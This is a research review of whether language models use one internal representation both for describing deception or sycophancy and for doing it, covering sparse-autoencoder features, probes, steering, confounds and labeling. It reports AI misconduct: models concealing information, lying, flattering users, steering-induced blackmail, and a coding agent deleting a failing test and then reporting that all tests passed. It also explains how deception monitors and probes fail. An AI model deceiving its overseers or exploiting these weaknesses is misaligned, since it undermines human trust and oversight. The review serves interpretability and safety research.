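# Topic or behavior: testing whether language models use the same internal representation for describing deception or sycophancy and for doing it

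## The claim that describing and doing share a representation

Language models can explain what a lie is or summarize a novel about a con man. They also sometimes mislead users, and they are prone to sycophancy, which means pleasing a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have found internal patterns that appear both when a model processes text about lying or flattery and when the model itself lies or flatters. A common reading of this finding, called the shared-representation claim, is that the model has one representation of deception, for example, and uses it both to understand deception in others and to deceive.

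If the claim is true, developers can use text about liars, which is plentiful, to find a model's internal representation of deception, then watch for it while the model works. Developers have begun to do something close to this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation during misconduct by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. If the claim is false, this kind of monitor could flag a model for writing an honest history of Watergate and fail to detect when the model itself lies.

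### Activations, directions and features

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token. When a model gives a customer a false delivery date, the activation at the date carries information about the date, the customer's question, the tone of the reply and perhaps the fact that the date is false, all mixed in the same numbers.

To separate the mixture, researchers look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list, and an activation's score on it says how strongly the pattern is present. With x for the activation and v for the direction, both n numbers long, the score is

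x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

The tokens of "You are a genius" would score higher on a good direction for flattery than those of "You made two errors." The idea that models store concepts as directions is an assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations from flattering replies and from plain ones, averages each set, and subtracts the plain average from the flattering one. The result points from plain toward flattering, but also toward anything else that differs between the two sets on average, such as longer replies or more exclamation marks.

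A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activation's values, so its weights define a direction in activation space. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes probes as the most commonly proposed technique for detecting deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), researchers trained probes on deception that models were instructed to produce and on deception that arose without instruction, then tested whether probes from one setting worked in the other.

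Both methods need someone to label the texts first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few parts:

x ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Each w is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's level at the token (zero or above), and b is a constant. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the levels, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the three SAEs that matter most for the claim. They used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The smallest SAE had about a million features and the largest about 34 million. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features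 may miss as much as a third of what the layer computes. One feature from the smallest SAE is most active on text where film characters fawn over emperors.

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, either by adding a direction to them or by holding a feature at a chosen level. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), adding directions for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge made the open models Gemma and Qwen less likely to give sycophantic answers. When Templeton's team holds feature i at level c, they keep the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, so the new activation is the old activation x plus a multiple of the feature's direction wᵢ, or x + (c − fᵢ)wᵢ. They do this at every token, including those in the user's message.

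Ablation is the reverse operation, in which a researcher removes a direction or sets a feature to zero and checks how the output changes. To test for sycophancy this way, a researcher would set a flattery feature to zero while a model answers a boastful user and see whether the flattery goes away.

### Two features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues wrote that Sonnet's features "both respond to and behaviorally cause abstract behaviors," which is close to claiming that describing and doing share a representation. Two of their examples are about sycophancy and deception.

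The first is a feature that Templeton and colleagues named "sycophantic praise." The texts that activate it most read like film subtitles. Courtiers toast the "most popular Emperor Nero," a servant tells his master that his wisdom is beyond question, and a henchman addresses his boss as "your Czarness." To test how the feature affects the assistant, they gave Sonnet a message from a user who claimed to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses," and wanted an opinion. By default, Sonnet politely replied that the saying was a good one but an old idiom, in use since at least the 1800s. With the feature set to five times its maximum (the highest level it reached on the SAE's training text), Sonnet called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would rank among the greatest utterances in history, and told the user "You are an unmatched genius." The steered reply also accepted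 the false claim that the saying was new, so the feature changed more than the tone.

The second feature is "secrecy or discreetness." Some of its top texts are film lines about black ops and about blood that must flow only in the shadows. Others come from forum-style discussion, including advice that nobody need find out about something, a remark on giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a complaint that secret laws can compel companies. When this feature was set to five times its maximum, Sonnet used a scratchpad, a space for reasoning before it replies, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

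The label "describing" covers two different cases here. The praise texts show characters flattering someone, so the feature is active on flattery that somebody else performs. Most of the secrecy texts contain no lie at all. People in them talk about secrecy, and some favor decent kinds of it, such as anonymous giving. Such talk is less like a plan to deceive a user than a film courtier's praise is like an assistant's praise. In a parallel to the secrecy case, a later study, *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), found that steering a "secrets/confidentiality" feature together with one for obscuring information shifted deceptive behavior more than steering control pairs did.

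Templeton's team also examined an untruth that Sonnet produced without steering. They asked it to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, though a model of this type cannot forget on request something still in its conversation. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet repeated the word and explained that it could not actually forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect. This is the most natural case in the study because the false statement came before the intervention. However, the feature the researchers singled out was for inner conflict, and raising it made the model more honest.

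Difference-in-means directions did worse than features at steering the model. For seven cases where steering with a feature worked, the researchers built a difference-in-means direction from the same one or two pairs of example texts that were enough to locate the feature. These directions worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement but failed in the other five cases, including secrecy and sycophancy. The researchers attributed the failures to the tiny number of examples and did not rule out that directions built from larger sets would do as well as the features or better. A failed attempt to steer with a direction built from a handful of texts is therefore weak evidence that no usable direction exists.

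### Where feature names come from

An SAE returns numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, sort the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and describe what the top ones have in common. Templeton's team drew their passages from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of mostly web text, and showed examples from the top 20. Claude wrote most of the descriptions for a longer list of safety-related features in the appendix. The list includes "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" and "References to entities that are deceived." Names like these describe what a passage is about.

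Feature names can also reflect the interests of whoever chooses them. One feature appears in the main text as "treacherous turns," an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Its top passages are complaints about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market and about prosecutors who go back on their word. The appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event." Both names fit the passages, but only the first makes the feature sound like a warning about AI.

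The researchers checked the names of only four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, all picked for their plain meanings. They had Claude 3 Opus rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well roughly a thousand passages per feature matched the proposed meaning. Passages where the feature was strongly active matched well, and those where it was weakly active matched less well. The researchers had more difficulty testing whether a feature becomes active on every text that fits its name, which for a deception feature determines how many lies a monitor would miss.

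Neither the text used to train the SAEs nor the text used to name their features included dialogue in the Human/Assistant format, which is how people use Claude. This makes the steering results more impressive, because a feature learned from web text changed an assistant's behavior in a setting absent from the SAE's training data. That would be hard to explain if flattery in films and flattery by an assistant had nothing in common inside the model. But an SAE trained without assistant dialogue is also unlikely to form a feature for something that happens only there. If Sonnet had a way of deceiving users that was specific to its role as an assistant, these SAEs would probably have split it among features for human behavior or left it in the part of the model's activations they failed to reconstruct.

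### What the researchers themselves warned about

When interpreting active features, Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They wrote that the existence of a deception feature is unsurprising, since varied training text contains many stories of betrayal and of "sycophantic yes-men." They were more interested in when such features become active.

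In one small experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet innocuous questions about itself, such as how it was doing, and set aside the features that were also active for a question about the weather. One of the remaining features was described as concerning people who answer "I'm fine," or give some other positive but insincere reply, when asked how they are. The feature could be active because the question itself belongs to that kind of exchange, whatever reply follows, so its activity doesn't show that Sonnet was about to be insincere. The researchers make a similar point about other features from the same experiment, noting that a model may use features for emotions while telling a user that it has no emotions.

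High activation does not mean that the model is using a feature for its output. On two prompts that Templeton's team examined in full, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much ablating it changed the output was about 0.12. The team said that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently and have no function, and gave this as the reason for their steering experiments.

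Steering is also limited because interesting results usually required setting a feature outside the range it reached on the training text, as with the factor of five for praise and secrecy. (At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produces nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.) When the researchers forced a hatred feature to twenty times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, and they noted that this did not mean it would say racist things in normal operation. Similarly, the scratchpad plan to lie shows that the secrecy direction can produce a lie when artificially amplified, but it does not show whether that direction is involved when Claude misleads someone without steering.

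### The argument from reuse

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, fit these findings into a general account of what an AI assistant is. A model is first pre-trained to predict the next token of books, articles, forum threads and other text, mostly by and about people. To predict such text well, it has to model the people in it to some degree. In their example, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only pre-training continues the story, David gives a lukewarm reference and Linda's chances fade. A sensible continuation has to draw on what David wants and what Linda does not know. Deception also depends on such motives and gaps in knowledge, and a model that has learned to continue millions of such stories should represent them internally in some way.

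Developers then train the model further to answer as "the Assistant," a character in a dialogue with a user. According to the persona selection model, this second phase mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned in pre-training. The model would then have little need for a second representation of flattery or concealment, because it could reuse the one it already has. Marks and colleagues argue that the evidence goes against the alternative, in which the model learns the Assistant's behavior from scratch, with internal patterns unrelated to those for people in stories. SAEs trained on a pre-trained model usually transfer well to the same model after its later training.

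Their more direct evidence is a list in *The persona selection model* of three features that are active both on stories and on Claude's own conduct:

- In Claude 3 Sonnet, an "inner conflict" feature is active on stories about characters with ethical dilemmas and when the model faces one itself.
- In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" is active on stories of concealment and when the model fails to reveal something it knows.
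- In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "panic" feature is active on descriptions of panicking people and when the model receives a threat of shutdown.

They then cite the 2024 steering results as causal evidence, arguing that features strongly active on text where humans are sycophantic or secretive bring out the same behavior in the Assistant when used for steering.

The examples are weaker individually than they look together. The panic case shows this most clearly, because a shutdown threat is alarming text whoever receives it, so a feature that only responded to alarming text would be active on it just as it is on a story. For inner conflict, the published case from 2024 seems to be the forgotten word, which is a dilemma only in a loose sense. The second example is the closest to actual deception. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report for that model, discusses it under deception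 by omission, and in one incident there the model omitted concerning information about Anthropic. The same document has a section on "internal conflation of roleplay with deception," a heading that suggests play-acting, where nobody is fooled, can look much like deception in the model's internal representations. The summary of the steering results also slightly overstates the result for secrecy, since several of that feature's top texts discuss secrecy without showing anyone practice it.

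Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may overestimate how often models reuse representations from pre-training. These representations may be easier to interpret with current tools than those a model acquires later, in which case researchers would find mostly reused ones. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

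Even so, they firmly predict that when the Assistant deceives, the model will represent its deception much as it represents deceptive people in its training text. They expect this to keep audits of a model's internals workable, because developers can build probes for deception by studying it in human text. By contrast, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats a single "deception" feature that is active in every lie as the easiest possible case for a detector, and expects by default that simpler kinds of deception use separate, special-purpose mechanisms. Natarajan and colleagues (2026), whose work *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* summarizes, found that different types of deception can have different representations, though some of these overlap heavily. The argument from reuse makes a shared representation plausible, but it doesn't establish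 whether any particular direction is one.

### An essay about lying and a lie

Suppose a user asks a model for an honest essay on how used-car dealers hide a car's true mileage. In another conversation, the model works for such a dealer and tells a buyer that a car has done 40,000 miles when its records show 90,000. Both texts mention cars, buyers and mileage, and both can appear in the same chat format after prompts of similar length. If the model plans its answer in a scratchpad, the second text may even contain words like "hide" and "secret." Sonnet's deception under steering began this way, with a written plan to lie.

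A direction that scores high on both conversations has therefore passed a rather easy test. It might respond to their shared vocabulary, subject or format. It might represent the general idea of deception, which the model needs for the essay as well as for the lie. It could also separate true statements from false ones whether or not the model produced them, a possibility that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises. In that case, it would score the false mileage the same way if the essay merely quoted it. Only one of the two conversations leaves a buyer deceived, and high scores on both don't show whether the direction tracks that difference or something the essay and the lie have in common.

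## What each explanation predicts

A direction that scores high on both the essay about hidden mileage and the lie about mileage could be a topic feature, a behavior feature, a general-concept feature, or a feature of the prompt's format or instructions. These explanations make different predictions only for texts in which the model either describes the behavior or engages in it, but not both.

### Four explanations

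A topic feature tracks what a text is about, including the vocabulary typical of the subject. Words like "fraud" and "tampered" would raise its score in a news report, a novel or the model's own scratchpad. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their 2025 deception probes depend partly on whether a scenario is about deception, as Jayabahu points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

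A behavior feature tracks what the model itself is doing, whatever it is writing about. It would be active when the model misleads a buyer about mileage or a delivery date, and inactive when the model writes truthfully about swindlers. A deception monitor would ideally use a feature like this.

A general-concept feature represents the abstract idea of deception, and the model uses it both to describe deception and to deceive, so the shared-representation claim is true of it. The choice between "topic" and "behavior" leaves out this possibility. If a direction is active on honest text about lying, it is not a pure behavior feature, but it may still do more than track the topic.

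The best evidence that models have general-concept features comes from work on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the activations over its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. Because every emotion covered the same topics, a story's topic should have had little influence on its emotion's direction. The directions also picked up emotional meaning when the wording barely changed. In the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain," the scores on these directions shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Although the directions came from stories about fictional characters, steering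 with them changed how the model behaved as the Assistant, including how often it flattered users or resorted to blackmail.

Sofroniew's team found that these emotion directions represent whichever emotion matters to the text at that point, regardless of whose it is. A deception feature that worked the same way would be active when the model lies, when a user complains about being lied to, and when the model writes an honest history of Watergate. So the model could use the same feature for describing deception and for deceiving, and that feature could still be a poor monitor for lying. The researchers also think their directions probably retain some quirks of the story dataset, even after they removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text.

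A format or instruction feature tracks how the prompt is built, such as whether it is a chat, includes a scratchpad or tells the model to lie. In common training data for deception probes, such a feature is easy to mistake for one about deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a pair of examples in which a user asks for a fact and the assistant gives identical answers. Only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) differs, describing the assistant as honest in one example and deceptive in the other. A direction that separates the two examples therefore cannot depend on what the assistant says. It may represent a readiness to deceive, or it may only respond to the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

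Natarajan and colleagues, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), trained about 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompts for the training pairs accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They concluded that probes trained on such pairs detect the intent to deceive. But the performance of a probe that detected only instructions would also depend heavily on its training prompts, so the finding doesn't favor the intent explanation.

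*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and checked whether existing probes could tell the characters' false answers from the default assistant's true ones. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one the default prompt, so a probe could have separated them by the prompt alone. When the researchers put both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for one probe and from 0.90 to 0.33 for another, but barely changed for two others.

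A score below 0.5 means that a probe ranks the answers backward, which suggests that it tracks something opposed to truth in that test. That could be obedience, because a model playing a flat-earther disobeys its prompt if it admits that the Earth is round. To check, von Klinski's team wrote arithmetic questions in which the wrong answer obeyed a formatting rule and the right answer broke it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the researchers regard the exception as inverted. Much of what these probes measured as honesty seems to have been compliance with instructions.

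### The two-by-two design

Researchers can test the explanations against one another by classifying each text according to whether it is about deception and whether the model deceives in it. This gives four combinations, and the car dealer's chatbot can provide examples of each.

| | The model deceives | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **The text is about deception** | A buyer asks whether the dealer has ever tampered with mileage. The records show tampering, and the model denies it. | The model writes an accurate essay on how dealers hide mileage. |
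| **The text is about something else** | The model tells a buyer that a car has done 40,000 miles when the records show 90,000. | The model gives a buyer the correct mileage. |

The false mileage belongs in its cell only if the text contains no talk of hiding anything, so a scratchpad plan to lie would move it to the cell with the false denial. The explanations predict these scores:

| Explanation | False denial (topic and behavior) | Honest essay (topic only) | False mileage (behavior only) | True mileage (neither) |
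|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic feature | High | High | Low | Low |
| Behavior feature | High | Low | High | Low |
| General-concept feature | High | High | High | Low |
| Format or instruction feature | Depends on prompt | Depends on prompt | Depends on prompt | Depends on prompt |

Topic, behavior and general-concept features all score high on the false denial and low on the true mileage statement, so comparing those two texts cannot distinguish them. The other two texts can, because a general-concept feature scores high on both, while a topic feature scores low on the false mileage statement and a behavior feature scores low on the honest essay.

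A format or instruction feature can produce the same scores as any other row if the researcher doesn't control the prompts carefully. For example, if the system prompt includes "deceive the buyer" in both cells where the model deceives, an instruction feature produces the same scores as a behavior feature. The essay also differs from the other replies in length and style, so a direction might separate it from them by style alone. A truthful "yes" to the buyer who asks about tampering would work better in that cell, because it would match the false denial in question, format and length.

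Existing probes can misclassify honest text that looks deceptive. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on harmless falsehoods, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor's rehearsal of a lying character's line. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36% of cases in which the model translated or paraphrased a character's lie. A probe that detected only the topic of deception should have flagged those cases just as often. Gupta's team suggests that the probes detect role-play or factual error as well as the subject of deception.

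With average scores for all four cells, a researcher can work out how much of a direction's activity comes from topic and how much from behavior. Suppose that a direction averages 10 on false denials, 8 on honest essays, 2 on false mileages and 0 on true ones. The topic effect is the average change when the subject becomes deception and the model's conduct stays the same:

topic effect = ½ [(10 − 2) + (8 − 0)] = 8

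The behavior effect is the average change when the model starts to deceive and the subject stays the same:

behavior effect = ½ [(10 − 8) + (2 − 0)] = 2

The interaction is the difference between the effect of deceiving in texts about deception and its effect in other texts:

interaction = (10 − 8) − (2 − 0) = 0

An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. A researcher who compared only false denials with true mileages would find a gap of 10 and might attribute all of it to deception, even though the model's behavior accounts for only 2. A pure behavior feature, with averages of 10, 0, 10 and 0 in the same order, would produce the same gap.

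A nonzero interaction changes how the two effects should be interpreted. If the averages were 10, 0, 0 and 0, both effects would be 5, even though the direction is active only when the model deceives in a text about deception. The interaction of 10 would show this. A general-concept feature might instead produce a negative interaction, with averages such as 10, 9, 9 and 0, if either the topic or the behavior alone is enough to activate it almost fully.

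When a direction responds to both topic and behavior, the averages alone don't show whether it represents a general concept. Averages of 10, 5, 5 and 0 would fit a general-concept feature, but also a direction halfway between a topic feature and an unrelated behavior feature. To tell these apart, a researcher can compute two directions. The first uses only honest texts and subtracts the average for neutral subjects from the average for deception. The second uses only neutral subjects and subtracts the average for honest replies from the average for deceptive ones. If the model uses a general concept, the two directions should overlap, and the first should also score high on the false mileage. If the features are unrelated, the directions would be nearly perpendicular, and the first would not score high on the false mileage.

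### How difference in means mixes topic and behavior

Difference in means often produces blended directions, and a little algebra shows how large each part is. Suppose that a text about deception adds a vector t to the activation, and that the model's own deception adds a vector b. If a fraction p of the texts in a set is about deception and the model deceives in a fraction q, the average activation for the set is

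a + p t + q b,

where a stands for everything else. Subtracting the average of set 0 from that of set 1 cancels a, provided that the sets are otherwise alike, and leaves the direction

d = (p₁ − p₀) t + (q₁ − q₀) b

Now let the model deceive in every text of set 1 and in none of set 0, and let 90% of set 1 and 10% of set 0 be about deception. Topic differs between the sets by 0.8 and behavior by 1.0, so

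d = 0.8 t + b

Behavior has the larger multiplier, but the lengths of the vectors matter too. If t and b are perpendicular, with lengths of 5 and 2, the topic part of d has a squared length of 4² = 16 and the behavior part has one of 2² = 4. Topic then makes up 16/20, or 80%, of the direction's squared length. Relative to the true mileage, the scores are:

- honest essay: t · d = 0.8 × 5² = 20
- false mileage: b · d = 1.0 × 2² = 4
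- false denial: 20 + 4 = 24

An honest text about lying scores five times as high as a lie on a neutral subject, although the researcher labeled every text correctly. Even a slight imbalance in how many texts in each set are about deception can distort the scores. With these lengths, the honest text and the lie would score the same if 58% of set 1 and 42% of set 0 were about deception, since 0.16 × 25 = 4.

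In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mixing. They took examples of ten concepts from a general steering benchmark, sorted them by topic and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and about 90% of the other came from a single topic. They then compared the resulting steering directions with the topic direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On the skewed set, a version of difference in means that subtracts the average of all the concepts produced a direction with a cosine of 0.849. Topic therefore made up about 72% (0.849²) of that direction's squared length, not far from the 80% in the example above.

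The mixing also made steering worse. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, fluency and attention to the user's request, the score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers used the topic labels to find and remove the topic part of the direction, the score rose to 0.583. The benchmark was general, so the size of the loss may differ for deception.

Removing the topic part is also riskier when the question is whether two things share a representation. If the model has a general concept of deception, t and b overlap, and removing t also removes the overlapping part of b, which is what the researcher is testing for. Balancing the topics before computing the direction avoids this problem.

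A direction can also pick up the wording of answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradictory pairs, success almost always meant that the model answered "contradiction," and failure meant that it answered "entailment." The difference in means between successes and failures therefore partly captures the preference for one answer over the other. A deception dataset in which the honest answer is always "yes" and the lie is always "no" would have the same flaw. One remedy the paper describes is to give both sets the same mix of answers. This kind of confounding may help explain why, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), steering pushed nearly half of the inputs in many datasets the wrong way. For some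 datasets, factors unrelated to the intended behavior explained a large share of the variation.

A linear probe can do better than difference in means on the 90/10 data. A probe that relied on topic would misclassify the one text in ten that breaks the link between topic and behavior, so training pushes it toward b. If no text broke the link, training would have no such errors to correct.

### Labels that training data cannot separate

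Jayabahu worked out what happens in that extreme case and tested it with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well gives an ally the true bit and a rival the false one. In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters whose meanings change at random from trial to trial.

Each trial has a secret true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer the game calls for. If the true bit is 1, an ally should hear 1 and a rival should hear 0. The prescribed answer therefore matches the true bit on every ally trial and differs from it on every rival trial.

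Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ally trials to read the true bit. On these trials, the true bit matches the prescribed answer, so training a probe to read the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. The training data therefore can't determine whether the probe's score means "the bit is 1" or "the answer should be 1."

On rival trials, the two readings conflict. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a true bit of 1, and s₀ its score on one with a true bit of 0. As a detector of the true bit, the probe has an AUROC of

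A(true bit) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where a tie counts as half. When the researcher scores the probe as a detector of the prescribed answer, the positive and negative cases trade places, because a true bit of 1 now goes with a prescribed answer of 0:

A(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

One score must be higher than the other or they must tie, so these probabilities add up to 1, and

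A(true bit) + A(prescribed answer) = 1

The result follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and any layer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.25 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reward to train Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, to play the game. After training, it lied to rivals on every trial tested. A probe trained on ally trials and applied to rival trials at the model's final layer had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit over three training runs, which by the identity above means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together so that the labels disagreed on some examples, had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit on held-out rival trials in all three runs. The true bit was still decodable, so the first probe's low score for it is not evidence that the model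 had learned to hide or erase the truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled rival trials, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The true bit also appears in the system prompt, and the probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial did no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 deeper in the model. When the prompt stated the bit, the probe could read it by layer 4. This difference makes simple copying less likely, although no model lied reliably in the harder version.

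The identity does not determine which reading is right. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. Testing a probe on more examples of the kind it was trained on doesn't show which reading is right either. Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B with a probe trained on a reference version, testing both on the first version. Both were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

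The same derivation applies to topic and behavior. If a researcher trains a probe only on false denials and true mileages, the labels "about deception" and "the model deceives" agree on every example. On honest essays and false mileages the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for topic and behavior must sum to 1. With the vectors from the earlier example, the difference in means on this training set would be t + b, which gives the essay a score of 25 and the false mileage a score of 4. If every text matched these averages, this direction would separate its training examples perfectly, but on the essays and false mileages it would have an AUROC of 1 for topic and 0 for behavior.

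In practice, two labels often agree on most examples and disagree on a few. Jayabahu gives a formula for datasets that present every case once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. The labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree when the model obeys. If it lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate k under the deceptive one, the share of examples on which they agree is

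½ [(1 − h) + k]

When asked by rivals, Gemma-2-9B always obeyed the instructions to be honest or to deceive. The share of trials on which it obeyed was therefore 1, and no probe trained on those examples could have separated lying from being told to lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of such trials when told to be honest and on 68.8% when told to deceive, so its share, averaged across the two instructions, was 0.785. A less obedient model makes a better test because it sometimes lies when told to be honest and answers honestly when told to deceive.

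The formula also shows how many trials a test needs. To collect 25 examples on which the labels disagree, a researcher would need about 100 trials if the labels agree on 75% of examples, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. Anyone can do this calculation for a published probe without access to the model if the study reports both lying rates. Jayabahu checked the four published methods closest to this design and found that none reported both rates.

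## Deciding when a model has actually deceived or flattered

The calculations above assume that someone has sorted the texts into those where the model deceives and those where it is honest. Usually a human annotator or another language model does this by reading the replies, and wording can mislead both. If a judge calls a reply deceptive because it sounds deceptive, the labels reflect the topic rather than whether the model deceived, and so will any direction computed from them.

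A few such mistakes are enough. Suppose a researcher has 100 texts in each cell of the two-by-two table. The judge labels 20 honest essays deceptive because they are full of talk about fraud, and 20 false mileages honest because nothing in them sounds suspicious. It labels everything else correctly, so it is right about 90% of the texts. But 60% of the texts in its deceptive set are now about deception, against 40% in its honest set, and the model really deceives in 90% of the first set and 10% of the second. The difference in means is

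d = 0.2 t + 0.8 b

With the earlier lengths of 5 for t and 2 for b, the honest essay scores 0.2 × 25 = 5 and the false mileage scores 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The direction therefore ranks an honest essay above a lie, even though the researcher balanced the dataset perfectly. If the judge labeled by topic alone, d would equal t and would look flawless when tested against more of that judge's labels.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning have a similar problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind accept that a reply is usually easy to label when the model has written out its plan to mislead. But a researcher who requires such a plan before labeling a reply deceptive will count every lie told without one as honest, and a probe that recognizes only written plans will then appear to detect all deception.

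### Falsehood, belief and aim

In the standard case of deception, a speaker says something false, believes it is false and aims to mislead someone. Falsehood is the easiest of these conditions to check. For example, a researcher can compare a car's mileage in the reply with the dealer's records. But checking one statement can miss other lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents there. The model admitted that they did but made up reassuring details, including that the rodents stayed away from the sanctuary. The reply counted as honest under MASK because the model had told the truth about the one fact being scored.

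Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers usually ask the same question in a neutral prompt and assume that the model still believes its answer when it says something else under pressure. This assumption can be wrong. When researchers used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the identity. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. After MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

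A model's aim is even harder to establish. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An observer could learn more by watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a model trained to answer falsely whenever the user is called Alice is probably producing a learned response, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

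Role-play also makes deception harder to identify, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may have no more intention of fooling anyone than an actor does. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

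### Knowingly false statements as a substitute

Researchers can avoid having to establish a model's motive by labeling known falsehoods, cases in which the model believes one thing and says another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes this substitute as promising because known falsehoods are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a model must be able to state them to deceive strategically.

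The substitute still depends on what the model believes. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may know they are wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Role-play also remains a problem. If Gemini knows it is only playing an agent, it is unclear whether statements that are false within the role-play count as known falsehoods, or even whether those that are true within it do.

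Counting only known falsehoods as deception also leaves out some ways of misleading people. A model can deceive a buyer with true statements chosen to hide a defect. In the comments under *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 post by Angelou and Smith, one of the two described a speaker who says whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. A detector of known falsehoods could miss this too.

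Known falsehoods are still a reasonable way to test the shared-representation claim if the researcher describes the result as a finding about known falsehoods. Agents that act as well as talk offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their reports, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed.

### When deceptive output has another cause

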